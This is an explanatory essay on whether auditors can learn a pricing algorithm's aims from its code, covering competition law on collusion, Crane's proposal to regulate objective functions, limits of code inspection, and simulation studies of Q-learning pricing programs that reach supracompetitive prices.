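# Auditing the code of pricing algorithms to find out what objectives they pursue

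## Pricing algorithms, their objectives and the law on collusion

A pricing algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows to set a price from market information, such as a seller's costs, stock and rivals' prices. Airlines and hotels have relied on such software for decades. *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) describes its later spread to online and physical shops, event tickets, restaurants and rented housing. Sellers like it because it can reprice many products as costs and demand change.

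Competition authorities worry that sellers who let software set their prices may end up charging more than competition would allow, whether or not anyone planned it. Some legal scholars, including Daniel Crane, think officials could address this by reading the code to find out the software's aims. How well that works depends on the kind of software, what "aim" means, and what the law forbids.

### From written rules to learned ones

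Suppose a bookseller competes online with one close rival that stocks the same titles. The simplest pricing software follows a rule written by a person, such as Chen's example, "match competitor A's lowest price, unless it drops below our minimum". If the minimum is $12 and the rival cuts a novel from $15 to $13, the software charges $13. If the rival then cuts the price to $11, the software charges $12. Its prices may change throughout the day, but its pricing rule, which maps what it observes to the price it sets, stays as the programmer wrote it. Many sellers use such software. Chen cites a study of a Dutch online marketplace in 2018, where more than 80 percent of the products with three or more sellers had at least one seller using simple repricing software, and another study that counted over 55,000 Amazon sellers among the customers of a single supplier.

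More elaborate software works in two steps, which the French Autorité de la concurrence and the German Bundeskartellamt describe in *Algorithms and Competition* (2019). In the estimation step, the software estimates how demand responds to price. In the optimisation step, it picks the best price given that estimate and rivals' past behaviour. Suppose the novel costs the bookseller $6, and the software estimates weekly sales of 100 copies at $10, 80 at $12 and 50 at $14. The profits would be $400, $480 and $400, so it sets the price at $12. A programmer has still specified how the software gets from data to price, even though the intermediate numbers are statistical estimates.

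A self-learning system finds its pricing rule from data or by trial and error. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019), the economist Joseph Harrington divides such a system into a pricing rule, which assigns a price to every situation the system can tell apart (for instance, "the rival charged $12 yesterday and stock is low"), and a learning rule, which changes the pricing rule in response to results. In reinforcement learning, the form of trial and error that economists usually simulate, the system mostly charges the price that has earned the most in the current situation and occasionally tries a different one. A failed experiment reduces profit temporarily, while a successful one improves the pricing rule permanently. As the rule improves, experiments sacrifice more profit for a smaller expected improvement, so the system makes fewer of them.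 The bookseller's manager chooses the measure of performance and the type of software, but she may be unable to predict the resulting prices or explain them afterwards.

Some pricing systems learn a rule once from past data and then keep it, while others continue learning as they trade. The most capable learning systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculations whose results depend on a great many parameters, the numbers set by training. According to Chen, businesses still rarely use neural networks designed specifically for pricing, though Uber and Lyft use reinforcement learning to match drivers with riders. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have also attracted interest for pricing because sellers can get them ready-made.

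The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt call an algorithm "descriptive" if a person can work out its strategy from the code or from a description of it, and a "black box" if its behaviour is hard to interpret even with access to the code. Algorithms that learn are more likely to be black boxes, but not all of them are. A system that estimates and then optimises may include some learning and still be readable. Chen also points out that a set of individually simple rules can become enormously complex.

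### Five meanings of "objective"

The manager now installs a self-learning system and sets it to maximise profit. At least five things could be called the system's objective.

- The business aim: what the firm wants from the software. The manager in Harrington's version of the story is unhappy with thin margins. Another might want to clear the warehouse, or to win customers from the rival.
- The objective function: the quantity, written in the code, that the system is built to maximise. "Profit" has to become a formula at this point, for example the sum of present and future profits with less weight on the distant ones.
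- The training feedback: the figures that reach the system after each price it tries, such as the day's revenue less the wholesale cost of the books sold. If nobody enters the books that customers send back, the feedback overstates profit.
- The learned aim: what the trained system's behaviour in fact tends towards. That could be high profit in all conditions, or something that merely went along with profit during training, such as staying just under the rival's price.
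- The market effect: what happens to prices, sales and readers once the system is at work. It depends on the rival's software as much as on the bookseller's own.

A manager's aims, the software's objective function and the effect on the market can easily differ. A manager who cares about goodwill may buy software whose formula has no term for it. The market effect may not appear in either seller's objective function. In simulations, learning systems programmed only to maximise profit have arrived at high prices together, and Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. An official who finds an instruction to maximise profit in the code has learned the objective function. But a seller in fierce competition and a member of a cartel could both use that instruction, so the official also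 needs to know how the system tries to maximise profit.

### Collusion as economists define it

Harrington uses a table of profits to show how competition differs from collusion. A bookseller and its rival can each charge a low or a high price. The first number in each cell is the bookseller's profit, and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
|---|---|---|
| Bookseller charges low | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
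| Bookseller charges high | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

The bookseller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does. It earns 2 instead of 1 if the rival charges low, and 6 instead of 4 if the rival charges high. The rival is in the same position, so both charge low and earn 2 each, although each would earn 4 if both charged high. The high price is supracompetitive, meaning that it is above the price firms would charge if each did the best it could given its rivals' prices.

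Harrington defines collusion as firms' use of strategies that reward a rival for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. A supracompetitive price alone is not enough, since a government could impose one by law, or a firm could set one alone and lose customers. In economic theory, the bookseller can use rewards and punishments to get its rival to charge the high price as well. One such strategy is to charge the high price as long as both firms have always done so, and to charge the low price permanently once either firm has charged it. If both firms follow this strategy, undercutting earns the bookseller 6 instead of 4 once, and 2 instead of 4 in every later period. Undercutting therefore leaves the bookseller worse off if it values a dollar of profit in the next period at more than fifty cents today.

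Harrington compares the arrangement to a self-enforcing contract. No court enforces it, so the punishment for breaking it must be severe enough to deter, and the firms that impose the punishment must have an interest in carrying it out. The link between one firm's price today and the other's price tomorrow makes the conduct collusive. That link is part of the pricing rules, and a list of prices may not show it.

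### Why the law looks for an agreement

Collusion in this sense is not in itself illegal under American or European law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, which courts have come to read as a ban on agreements between competitors to limit competition. The Supreme Court has described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Judge Richard Posner, quoted by Harrington, observed that the section does not oblige sellers to compete but "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete".

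Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without a formal agreement. Firms may still "adapt themselves intelligently", as the European Court of Justice put it, to what their competitors do or will foreseeably do. When such adaptation on both sides leads to high prices, lawyers call it tacit collusion or conscious parallelism, and it is lawful. American law is similar. *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that parallel conduct breaks Section 1 only when combined with an agreement or with "plus factors", circumstances which indicate that the firms coordinated.

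The economist's and the lawyer's definitions are closer than this suggests. A reward–punishment scheme is profitable only if each firm believes that the others follow it too, which is already something like a meeting of minds. Courts also ask how the firms reached that understanding, because the same prices can arise with or without one. Suppose the bookseller raises a price by $2, the rival follows the next day, and the pattern repeats month after month. Publishers may have raised their wholesale prices, in which case two competing shops would both pass the increase on. Or the first shop may have raised its price as an invitation, which the rival accepted knowing that the first shop would otherwise go back to its old price. Only the managers' strategies would distinguish the two explanations, and a court cannot observe those directly.

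A court can look for letters, calls and meetings. American courts require evidence that tends to exclude independent action, and Harrington finds that plaintiffs who succeed have almost always shown an overt act of communication. Interdependent pricing is also hard to ban directly. Judge Stephen Breyer thought it undesirable but "close to impossible" to remedy, since a court can hardly tell a firm to ignore how competitors will react when it sets prices. But the communication can be public. In 2016 the European Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had engaged in a concerted practice by regularly announcing price rises publicly and well in advance, because the announcements may have served to inform competitors more than customers.

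Software fits awkwardly into this scheme. Harrington argues that nobody violates Section 1 if both booksellers install self-learning systems, neither knowing about the other's, and prices and profits then gradually rise. The managers did not foresee the outcome, and he doubts that a court would find a meeting of minds between two programs that exchanged nothing except market prices. Gosselin and colleagues had objected in 2017 that software is always the product of its programmers, who can program it to comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington answers that compliance only means avoiding the kind of communication that the law forbids to human managers. His answer seems right as an account of the doctrine, and it is also why he wants the doctrine changed.

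The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt read European law much as Harrington does. A system that only watches and reacts to rivals' public prices would usually count as intelligent adaptation, but two systems that exchanged sensitive information would meet the requirement of communication. The two authorities leave open when a firm is liable for what its software does. One approach would treat the program like an employee, whose acts count as the firm's own even if the firm did not know of them. Another would ask whether the firm took reasonable care and could have foreseen the result.

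Recent changes have affected the margins of these rules more than their core. The US Justice Department holds that longstanding Sherman Act principles apply in full to conduct carried out through new technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). California went further with AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, but the law covers only "common" pricing algorithms, which Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* defines as those with two or more users that draw on competitors' data. It does not cover a bookseller running its own proprietary tool, as Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* confirms. In Europe, authorities can also use Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position and requires no agreement. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on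 the application of Article 102* (2026) in September. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, they acknowledge that authorities have rarely used the article against firms that hold a dominant position together through tacit coordination, but add that enforcement "may still be warranted", for instance where algorithms are involved.

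### What an auditor can look at

An audit here is an examination of a pricing system to establish how it works, what objectives it pursues and whether it breaks the law. An authority, an outside expert or the firm itself can carry one out.

An audit usually starts with documents. *Algorithms* (2021), a paper by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, recommends obtaining a firm's explanations and internal documents before examining the code, including those on the system's business context, its design, its performance targets and the function it maximised in training. The specifications that managers gave developers are also useful, because they are the most likely to contain the business aim, which may not appear in the code.

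The source code is the text that programmers wrote, and a firm's archive may hold every earlier version with the programmers' comments. An auditor can examine it without running it (static testing), either with software or by reading it. That may be enough for the bookseller's written rule, since the code contains the whole pricing rule. If the bookseller used a self-learning algorithm, the code would contain the objective function and the learning rule, but the prices would also depend on learned parameters stored in separate files. These parameters may change from day to day as the system learns, so a copy taken in June may be useless for explaining a price in March. The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt therefore suggest obtaining their values at several set times, or over a whole interval.

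An auditor can also use dynamic testing, which means running the system on chosen inputs and observing its prices. The CMA reports that researchers generally regard this as much more powerful than reading the code alone. It is most directly relevant to the learned aim. The auditor can lower the rival's price in the test by a dollar, keep everything else the same, and see what the bookseller's system does.

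Records are the logs kept in ordinary business of the data the system received, the prices it set, and the occasions on which a manager overruled it. They show which feedback the system actually received. An auditor can also use them to judge the market effect, but only with the rival's records as well. Even then, the CMA warns, an auditor may be able to show that price competition has weakened but find it much harder to determine each algorithm's part in this.

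## The argument that a machine's aims can be read in its code

A court can find out what managers did, but it cannot directly observe what they intended. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, the law professor Crane (2024) argues that with artificial intelligence, the aims can be inspected because someone has to specify them, but how the machine pursues them may be impossible to understand. Crane concludes that regulators will eventually have to examine the objective functions of such systems instead of looking for anticompetitive conduct.

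### Visible aims and hidden steps

American antitrust law generally treats motives as too elusive to regulate and relies on competition to push firms towards low prices and good products, whatever their managers want. In its 2001 Microsoft decision, a federal appeals court held that evidence of a monopolist's intent is relevant only for understanding the likely effect of the monopolist's conduct. There are some exceptions, such as attempted monopolisation, which requires specific intent.

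In Crane's view, a machine has no goals beyond those its programmers gave it, even if it learns from "rewards" for good results. Its objective function has the same implications whatever the programmers privately hoped, and a court can compel the firm to hand it over. Individual pricing decisions are harder to explain. A lawyer can ask a manager why she cut a price last Tuesday, but if a neural network made the cut, the best available explanation may be that such cuts made the most money in the long run.

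Crane illustrates the difficulty for existing law with an ice cream machine on a beach. Its owner programs it to maximise profit, but never to charge less than marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more ice cream. The machine learns to adjust its prices to the weather, the number of people on the beach, the music they are playing and the presence of other sellers. Whenever a rival turns up, it cuts its price to just above marginal cost, and rivals learn to stay away. The law prohibits predatory pricing, in which a firm sacrifices profit to drive out competitors, but this machine never sells at a loss and nobody programmed it to drive anyone out. An investigator would find only an instruction to maximise profit, which human managers also follow and antitrust law has never prohibited.

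Crane therefore expects regulation to cover the instruction a firm gives its system. A regulator might require a dominant firm's system to maximise the total benefit to society and then divide it among the firm, its customers and its workers by a set formula. The regulator would approve the objective function before the firm deployed the system, then monitor the firm's behaviour and outputs using AI tools about as capable as the firm's own. Working out how to achieve the objective would be "the AI's problem, not the regulator's". On a podcast of the Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute, Crane described such regulation as asking companies "to be accountable for what the objective function is".

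All this concerns a future in which a few giant firms dominate the economy. Crane calls the predictions "bold and perhaps speculative" and expects ordinary antitrust to last for another generation or more. He also concedes, in a footnote, that knowing a system's objective function does not make its outputs easy to predict, since they depend heavily on its data. That concession is a good reason to monitor outputs, but it sits uneasily with his statement that a regulator able to interpret the objective function "knows all it needs to know". Still, the claim about machines is general, and one can test it on the software that sellers use today. It has four premises, which Crane does not number:

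1. The system has an explicit objective function. Crane writes that objective functions "must be explicitly stated and coded".
2. Someone with access to the objective function can read it. With access, an AI's "intentions" are "perfectly clear and discernible".
3. The problem that the system is told to solve is the problem it solves. The first, he writes, "strictly determines" the second.
4. Knowing that problem tells the regulator what the law needs to know.

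### Two programs that a reader can understand

Chen describes a typical repricing tool for Amazon sellers, with options to match the lowest competing price and to raise the price to a preset level when there is no competition. Suppose the bookseller's manager has put together something similar for the novel:

```
if the rival is out of stock:   price = 18.00
otherwise:                      price = rival's price - 0.01
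if price is below 12.00:        price = 12.00
```

An auditor can work out every price that this program will set. If the rival has no copies, the price is $18. If the rival charges more than $12, the bookseller charges a cent less. If the rival charges $12 or less, the bookseller charges $12. The auditor may also notice that the price can go above $18, which the manager probably thought of as a maximum. If the rival charges $25, the program will charge $24.99.

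Strictly speaking, this program has no objective function, because it does not maximise anything. The first premise still holds if it also covers plain commands, which Crane says programmers must state explicitly too. The second premise holds easily. An auditor could even find a collusive strategy in a program like this. If it charged $18 for as long as the rival did, and $12 for thirty days after any undercutting, it would need one line to record the undercutting and another to count the days. But the auditor cannot find the manager's reasons in the code. The manager might want to undercut the rival by a cent to win customers or to clear the shelves, and nothing in the three lines explains why the minimum is $12 for a book that costs $6.

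In a second invented example, the program contains a formula called "profit", which subtracts the $6 cost from the price and multiplies the result by expected weekly sales. Another line picks the price with the highest profit. Here the first premise is literally true. A programmer can call anything "profit", so the auditor should read the formula as well as its name, but the formula is short. It shows that the program counts this week's profit on this title and gives no weight to next week's customers.

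The formula could also reveal a much more serious aim, such as maximising the sum of the bookseller's profit and an estimate of the rival's. In Harrington's table, a program that maximises only the bookseller's profit always charges the low price, while one that maximises the sum always charges the high price. If the rival charges the high price, the two profits add up to 8 when the bookseller charges high and 7 when it charges low. If the rival charges the low price, the sums are 7 and 4. Crane's argument is most persuasive here, because an auditor who read the formula would see this aim, whereas a manager who shared it could keep quiet about it.

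### When the aim is in many places

Real pricing programs may contain hundreds of rules, added by different people over several years. Ten yes-or-no conditions can produce up to 1,024 combinations, and thirty can produce more than a billion. The order of the rules can matter too. Suppose the bookseller sells the novel in hardback and paperback. One rule matches the rival's hardback price, another keeps the paperback $3 cheaper than the hardback, and a third sets a $12 minimum for the paperback. When the rival cuts its hardback to $14, the paperback will cost $12 if the program applies the minimum last, but $11 if it applies the $3 gap last.

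Each rule is easy to read, so satisfying the second premise mostly takes labour. The first premise is more doubtful, because one manager may have wanted to keep up with the rival, another to protect the margin on paperbacks, and nobody may ever have decided which mattered more. An auditor can infer what the rules tend to achieve together, but that is a conclusion about the program's behaviour, not an objective that somebody stated in the code.

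A program with a single profit formula can pose a similar problem, because its prices also depend on constraints and data. In the earlier example, the bookseller's software estimated demand and set a price of $12, for a weekly profit of $480. If the manager enters a minimum price of $14 on a settings page, the program charges $14 and its estimated weekly profit falls to $400. The objective function hasn't changed, so an auditor who read only that function would still expect a price of $12.

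The choice of data can have the same effect and leave less trace. Suppose the manager lets the program estimate demand only from weeks when the rival was out of stock. Customers had nowhere else to go in those weeks, so higher prices seem to lose few sales. The estimate is unchanged at $10, but it rises from 80 copies to 90 at $12 and from 50 to 75 at $14. The expected profits at those two prices are $540 and $600, so the program chooses $14. It is still maximising profit according to the formula, but its estimate of demand ignores the rival. The manager may have chosen those weeks deliberately or by accident.

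The US Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords, largely concerns such matters. According to Chen, the November 2025 proposal bars most use of competitors' nonpublic price data in training the software's models and essentially all use of competitors' nonpublic data in recommending rents. It also requires RealPage to give landlords more independent control over settings such as the highest and lowest acceptable price. The remedy concentrates on data, as expected in a case about sharing information between competitors. But an official who had asked only what RealPage's software was built to maximise would have missed much of what the government objected to.

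Crane could reply that the settings and the choice of data are also explicit, and that a regulator should demand them along with the code. That seems a reasonable fix, but it changes the second premise. The auditor now has to reconstruct the aim from several files, some of which the manager can change in a minute, rather than read it directly.

The repair is harder to make when the code calls an outside service. Pricing software is expensive to design and cheap to distribute, so Chen expects much of it to come from specialist suppliers or from the platforms on which sellers trade. The bookseller's own program might then do little more than send the title, cost and stock level to a supplier and charge the price it returns. An auditor could read all of that code and learn nothing about the aim. The objective function, if there is one, is on the computers of the supplier, which has its own commercial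 interests. A court order against the bookseller may not extend to the supplier. If the outside service is a large language model, the bookseller's code may contain an aim in plain English, such as "maximise long-run profit", but the auditor still has to find out what the model does with that instruction.

### Why disclosed code may not settle what a program does

Even if the auditor obtains everything, including the supplier's code, that may not be enough. Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold a computer system to account. Their main examples are official decisions, such as the choice of taxpayers to audit and the American visa lottery, but their argument about code also applies to pricing.

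Reading the code can establish what data a program takes in, what kind of output it can produce, and where it treats one input differently from another. An auditor can use that knowledge to sort the possible inputs into classes, as with the three cases in the bookseller's rule. If the program treats every input in a class alike, one test covers the whole class.

People miss things in code even when they have plenty of time. Heartbleed, a flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in software that anyone could inspect. It went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it too. An objective function should be easier to find than a small slip, since programmers usually have no reason to obscure it, but a firm that expects an investigation might have one. Kroll and colleagues mention the Underhanded C Contest,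 in which programmers compete to write code that looks innocent to other programmers but secretly misbehaves, for instance by skimming money from financial transactions.

A program's code may also not fully determine its behaviour. Most programs rely on other software, called dependencies, and the same line of code can do radically different things with a different version of one dependency. A program's behaviour may depend on the time of day or the other programs on the same computer. If the bookseller's software tries out prices at random and uses the clock to set the starting point for its random choices, an auditor who runs it again will get different prices unless the firm recorded the time. A learning system's code also does not include the learned parameters.

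There is also a mathematical limit, because no tool can correctly determine for every program whether it would ever charge more than $20. Such a tool could also determine whether any calculation ends. Adding a final line that charges $21 to a program that performs the calculation and sets no prices would produce a program that charges more than $20 only if the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine in every case whether a calculation ends. A theorem by Henry Gordon Rice extends the result to every nontrivial property of a program's behaviour.

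This also applies to the AI tools that Crane would give to regulators. It rules out only a tool that works on all programs, so it matters less in practice than it may seem. An auditor can prove a great deal about the bookseller's three lines, and about larger programs whose developers wrote them with such proofs in mind. Kroll and colleagues conclude that firms should design systems for inspection from the start, because an auditor may be unable to establish the same facts about an existing system.

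### Declaring a purpose and checking it afterwards

An authority could ask the firm to declare its program's aim instead of asking an auditor to discover it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider requiring a general statement of purpose and specific properties that the developer must make provable. The bookseller might declare that its software is meant to maximize weekly profit on each title, uses no information about rivals except their public prices, and never charges more than $18. An auditor can check the last two properties, and a check of the three-line program would soon turn up the price of $24.99. Developers already test their own software against its intended design, so the proposal extends a familiar practice to outsiders.

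An outsider also needs to know that the program being examined is the one that set the prices. Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments for this purpose. Before using its software, the bookseller runs the code and settings through a standard calculation that produces a short string of characters and a separate key. It publishes the string and keeps the code and key secret. Nobody can work out the code from the string, and the bookseller cannot later produce different code that matches it. If customers complain in June about March prices, a court can order the bookseller to hand over the code and key, then check them against the published string. A system that changes its pricing rule as it learns would need a new commitment for each version.

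The bookseller could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show the public that its committed program, applied to committed data, produced a particular price, without revealing the program or the data. This would suit a firm that treats its pricing method as a trade secret.

Commitments would strengthen Crane's plan for approving systems in advance, because approval means little if the firm then runs something else. This has happened with voting machines in the United States, where many jurisdictions require certified software but officials have often used updated, uncertified versions under pressure to add functions or fix bugs. Pricing software changes more often than voting software, so firms would presumably be more tempted to do the same.

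Verification shows only that a program matches its specification. Kroll and colleagues stress that the specification may still be incomplete, unlawful or bad policy. They also warn against vague laws that leave the details to programmers, who seldom have policy expertise and do not answer to voters. An order to maximise total benefit to society would make this problem acute. Before a program could carry it out, somebody would have to decide how many dollars of profit are worth an hour of a worker's time or a customer's disappointment.

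The first two premises hold for short rules and for simple programs with a profit formula, but they hold less well as the aim is spread across rules, settings, data and suppliers. Better access and advance declarations can partly make up for this, but they cannot establish the third premise, which concerns what a system does once it runs. Chen rejects the idea that an algorithm's behaviour follows directly and foreseeably from its designers' intent, and Crane himself cites a study in which the way pricing programs learned affected whether they arrived at monopoly or competitive prices. Testing the third premise requires evidence about how learning systems behave. The fourth premise requires it too, because the law addresses how a firm pursues profit.

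## Why the same profit objective can produce different prices

The same objective function is compatible with both competition and collusion, as a small example shows. This counts against Crane's fourth premise, that a regulator who knows what problem a system was given to solve knows enough to apply the law.

### One objective, two pricing rules

Suppose the bookseller and its rival each choose a high or a low price every week and earn the profits shown below. The bookseller's profit comes first in each cell.

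| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
|---|---|---|
| Bookseller charges low | 4, 4 | 10, 1 |
| Bookseller charges high | 1, 10 | 8, 8 |

As in Harrington's table, the low price earns more in any single week. But suppose both firms' programs maximise discounted profit. Each program multiplies each future week's profit by a discount factor, d, once for every week until it arrives, then adds up the results. If d is 0.9, a dollar next week counts as 90 cents and a dollar the week after as 81 cents.

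One possible pricing rule is to charge the low price every week. If the rival follows it, the bookseller earns 4 a week by charging low and 1 by charging high, so charging low every week maximises its discounted profit. The same is true for the rival, and each earns 4 a week when both follow the rule.

Another possible rule is to charge the low price in the week after exactly one firm charged low, and the high price in every other week. If both firms follow this rule, they charge high and earn 8 each. A bookseller that undercuts earns 10 this week and 4 next week, when both charge low, and then both return to the high price. Undercutting therefore doesn't raise its profit if 8 + 8d is at least 10 + 4d, which is true when d is at least 1/2. With a d of 0.9, the two-week total is 15.2 for keeping the price high and 13.6 for undercutting. The bookseller also has no reason to charge high in the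 punishment week, because it would earn 1 instead of 4 and cause another week of low prices.

So with a d of 0.9, each rule maximises discounted profit if the rival uses it too. An auditor would find the same objective function and discount factor in either case, although one rule earns the firms twice as much as the other and fits Harrington's definition of collusion. The bookseller's best rule depends on the rival's pricing rule, which is not in the bookseller's code.

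Crane accepts that an algorithm programmed only to maximise profits can learn to charge cartel prices, and takes this as a reason to regulate the objective itself. That may be a good reason, but today's law lets firms maximise profit, so finding that objective in the code does very little to show whether a firm has broken the law.

### How Q-learning works

To study which of the two rules a self-learning system would arrive at, economists have mostly used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that Chris Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can tell apart and a column for each price. Each entry is an estimate of the discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and then choosing the most profitable prices from then on. In the two-price example, the situation could be the pair of prices the firms charged last week.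 There are four such pairs and two prices, so the table would have eight entries.

Every week the program goes through the same steps:

1. It finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest number in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random. This is called exploration.
3. It records the profit and the new situation.
4. It updates the number for the price it has just charged and leaves all the others alone.

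The update formula is:

```
new Q(s, p) = (1 − a) × old Q(s, p)
              + a × [profit + d × highest Q in the next situation]
```

Here, s is the situation, p is the price, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the latest result gets.

Suppose a is 0.1, d is 0.9, and both firms charged the high price last week. The row for that situation contains 60 for the high price and 50 for the low one. The program and its rival both charge the high price again, and the program earns a profit of 8. The next situation is the same as before, so the highest number in its row is 60. The new number for the high price is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.9 × 60), or 60.2.

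The following week the program tries the low price as an experiment and earns 10. In the situation that follows, only the bookseller has undercut, and the highest number in that row is, say, 40. The number for the low price falls from 50 to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 40), or 49.6. It falls even though the program earned more that week than the week before, because undercutting led to a worse situation. In this way a program can learn that undercutting doesn't pay, even if none of its code refers to rivals, punishment or cooperation.

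A single Q-learning program will eventually find the best pricing rule if the conditions it faces don't change and it keeps trying every price in every situation. This isn't guaranteed when two programs learn at once, because each keeps changing the conditions the other faces. Researchers therefore have to run the programs to find out what prices they set.

### The simulations of 2020

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the best-known simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They gave each of two firms a Q-learning program, a similar but not identical product, and 15 possible prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each program took both firms' prices from the previous period as input, so its table held 3,375 numbers, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 situations. The programs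 chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

They measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion, where 0 percent is the competitive profit and 100 percent is the profit of a monopoly. The average gain was between 70 and 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and 85 percent for the combination they studied most closely. In about half of the sessions, each program's final rule was the best response to the other's. In the others the programs usually came close, and the average loss from not playing the best response was only 0.2 percent. They did not sort the sessions into collusive and competitive ones.

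To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled and then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it typically went down to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced undercut lost money overall in more than 95 percent of cases. The programs had apparently learned something like the second rule in the two-price example, though with a milder and more gradual punishment.

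Collusion also faded when theory predicts that it should. A lower discount factor makes future punishment matter less, and at 0.35 the average gain was only 16 percent. Gains were also small when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not punish each other. Adding competitors reduced the gain to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. Increasing the number of possible prices from 15 to 100 reduced the gain to 70 percent. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, a 2021 paper about firms that take turns setting prices, Timo Klein found that more possible prices could also change the pattern of prices. The programs reached collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from and increasingly ended up in cycles when they had more, though prices were still above the competitive level.

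The programs took a very long time to learn this. At the midpoint of the settings, a session needed 850,000 periods on average, or about 97 years if the bookseller changed its price once an hour. Calvano and colleagues point out that profits start to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its program in a simulated market, where a session takes a few seconds. But such training may not carry over to a real rival. When the researchers paired programs from different sessions, the average gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, but that would still be more than a year if prices changed hourly.

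### Changing the learning rule and keeping the objective

An ordinary Q-learning program learns only about the price it has just charged. A shopkeeper who sold nothing at $15 while the shop next door charged $14 would also infer that a price of $13 might have attracted customers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) tested how much this difference in learning affects prices.

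In a simulated market, two firms sell identical products that cost 2 each, and customers buy from the cheaper firm as long as it charges no more than 10. The competitive price is just above 2. The firms' pricing programs maximise only the current period's profit (a discount factor of zero) and have no record of past prices, so neither can reward or punish the other.

The economists ran 100 simulations with each of three learning rules:

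| What the program learns from | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Every price, by calculating what each would have earned | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| The price it charged, plus the fact that demand falls as price rises | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

The programs that learned only from the prices they charged got stuck at high prices. Their tables started with profit estimates between 10 and 20, although no firm could earn more than 8. The first time a program tried a price, it therefore earned less than estimated, lowered the estimate, and moved on to another price. In one simulation, both programs settled on a price of 8.89 and earned about 3.4 each from half of the market. Either could have earned about 6.8 by charging one step less. But its estimate for that lower price had fallen below 3.4 in earlier periods, when the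 rival was often cheaper, and the program never corrected the estimate because it no longer charged that price. Programs that calculate what every price would have earned correct the estimate immediately, so they undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

The difference between 3.4 and 6.8 is the seller's regret, which an auditor could also look for in sales records. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) relates Q-learning without memory to a rule that always picks whatever has earned the most so far, and shows that this rule's regret can remain large however long it runs.

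In a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2022), the same three economists added more firms. When the programs learned only from the prices they charged, every simulation with two firms ended above the competitive price, compared with about 72 percent with three firms, 20 percent with four and almost none with ten. Learning from every price also led to prices above the competitive level once the programs gave weight to future profits and could remember past prices, although these prices were significantly lower than with the other rule.

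All the programs in the table were told to maximise the current period's profit, and only their learning rules differed. An auditor who read only the objective function could not have told a market with a price of 2.13 from one with a price of 8.34. Crane, however, cites an earlier version of this research as an example of how the problem a system is told to solve determines the problem it actually solves.

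Crane could answer that the learning rule is also part of the instructions, and he describes an algorithm's design as "what it is told to do". The study would then support him, but the regulator would have to read much more than the objective function. Asker and colleagues list the goal, the starting values and the updating rule as separate choices the programmer makes. The regulator would also need to know what a given learning rule leads to, and the economists learned this mostly by running it. Replacing profit with a better objective, as Crane proposes, would not remove this difficulty, since a program can get stuck whatever it is set to maximise.

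### Collusion or failed learning?

The programs that got stuck at 8.89 charged high prices without colluding in Harrington's sense. Were the programs of 2020 doing anything different? *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes the distinction economists now use between genuine and spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs simply have not learned that undercutting would be more profitable.

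In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even more with neither memory nor any weight on future profits than with both. Programs that lack both cannot be colluding. Calvano and colleagues designed the forced undercuts in their 2020 study partly to rule out the explanation that prices were high without collusion. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back to a resting point.

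In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to Asker and colleagues, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. The programs in Asker and colleagues' simulations explored mechanically, switching away from each price when it earned less than expected. According to the reply, programs that learn only from the prices they charge learn genuine collusion when they explore randomly. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin disagreed. According to the summary in *Learning to Charge More*, their 2023 paper attributed such outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms.

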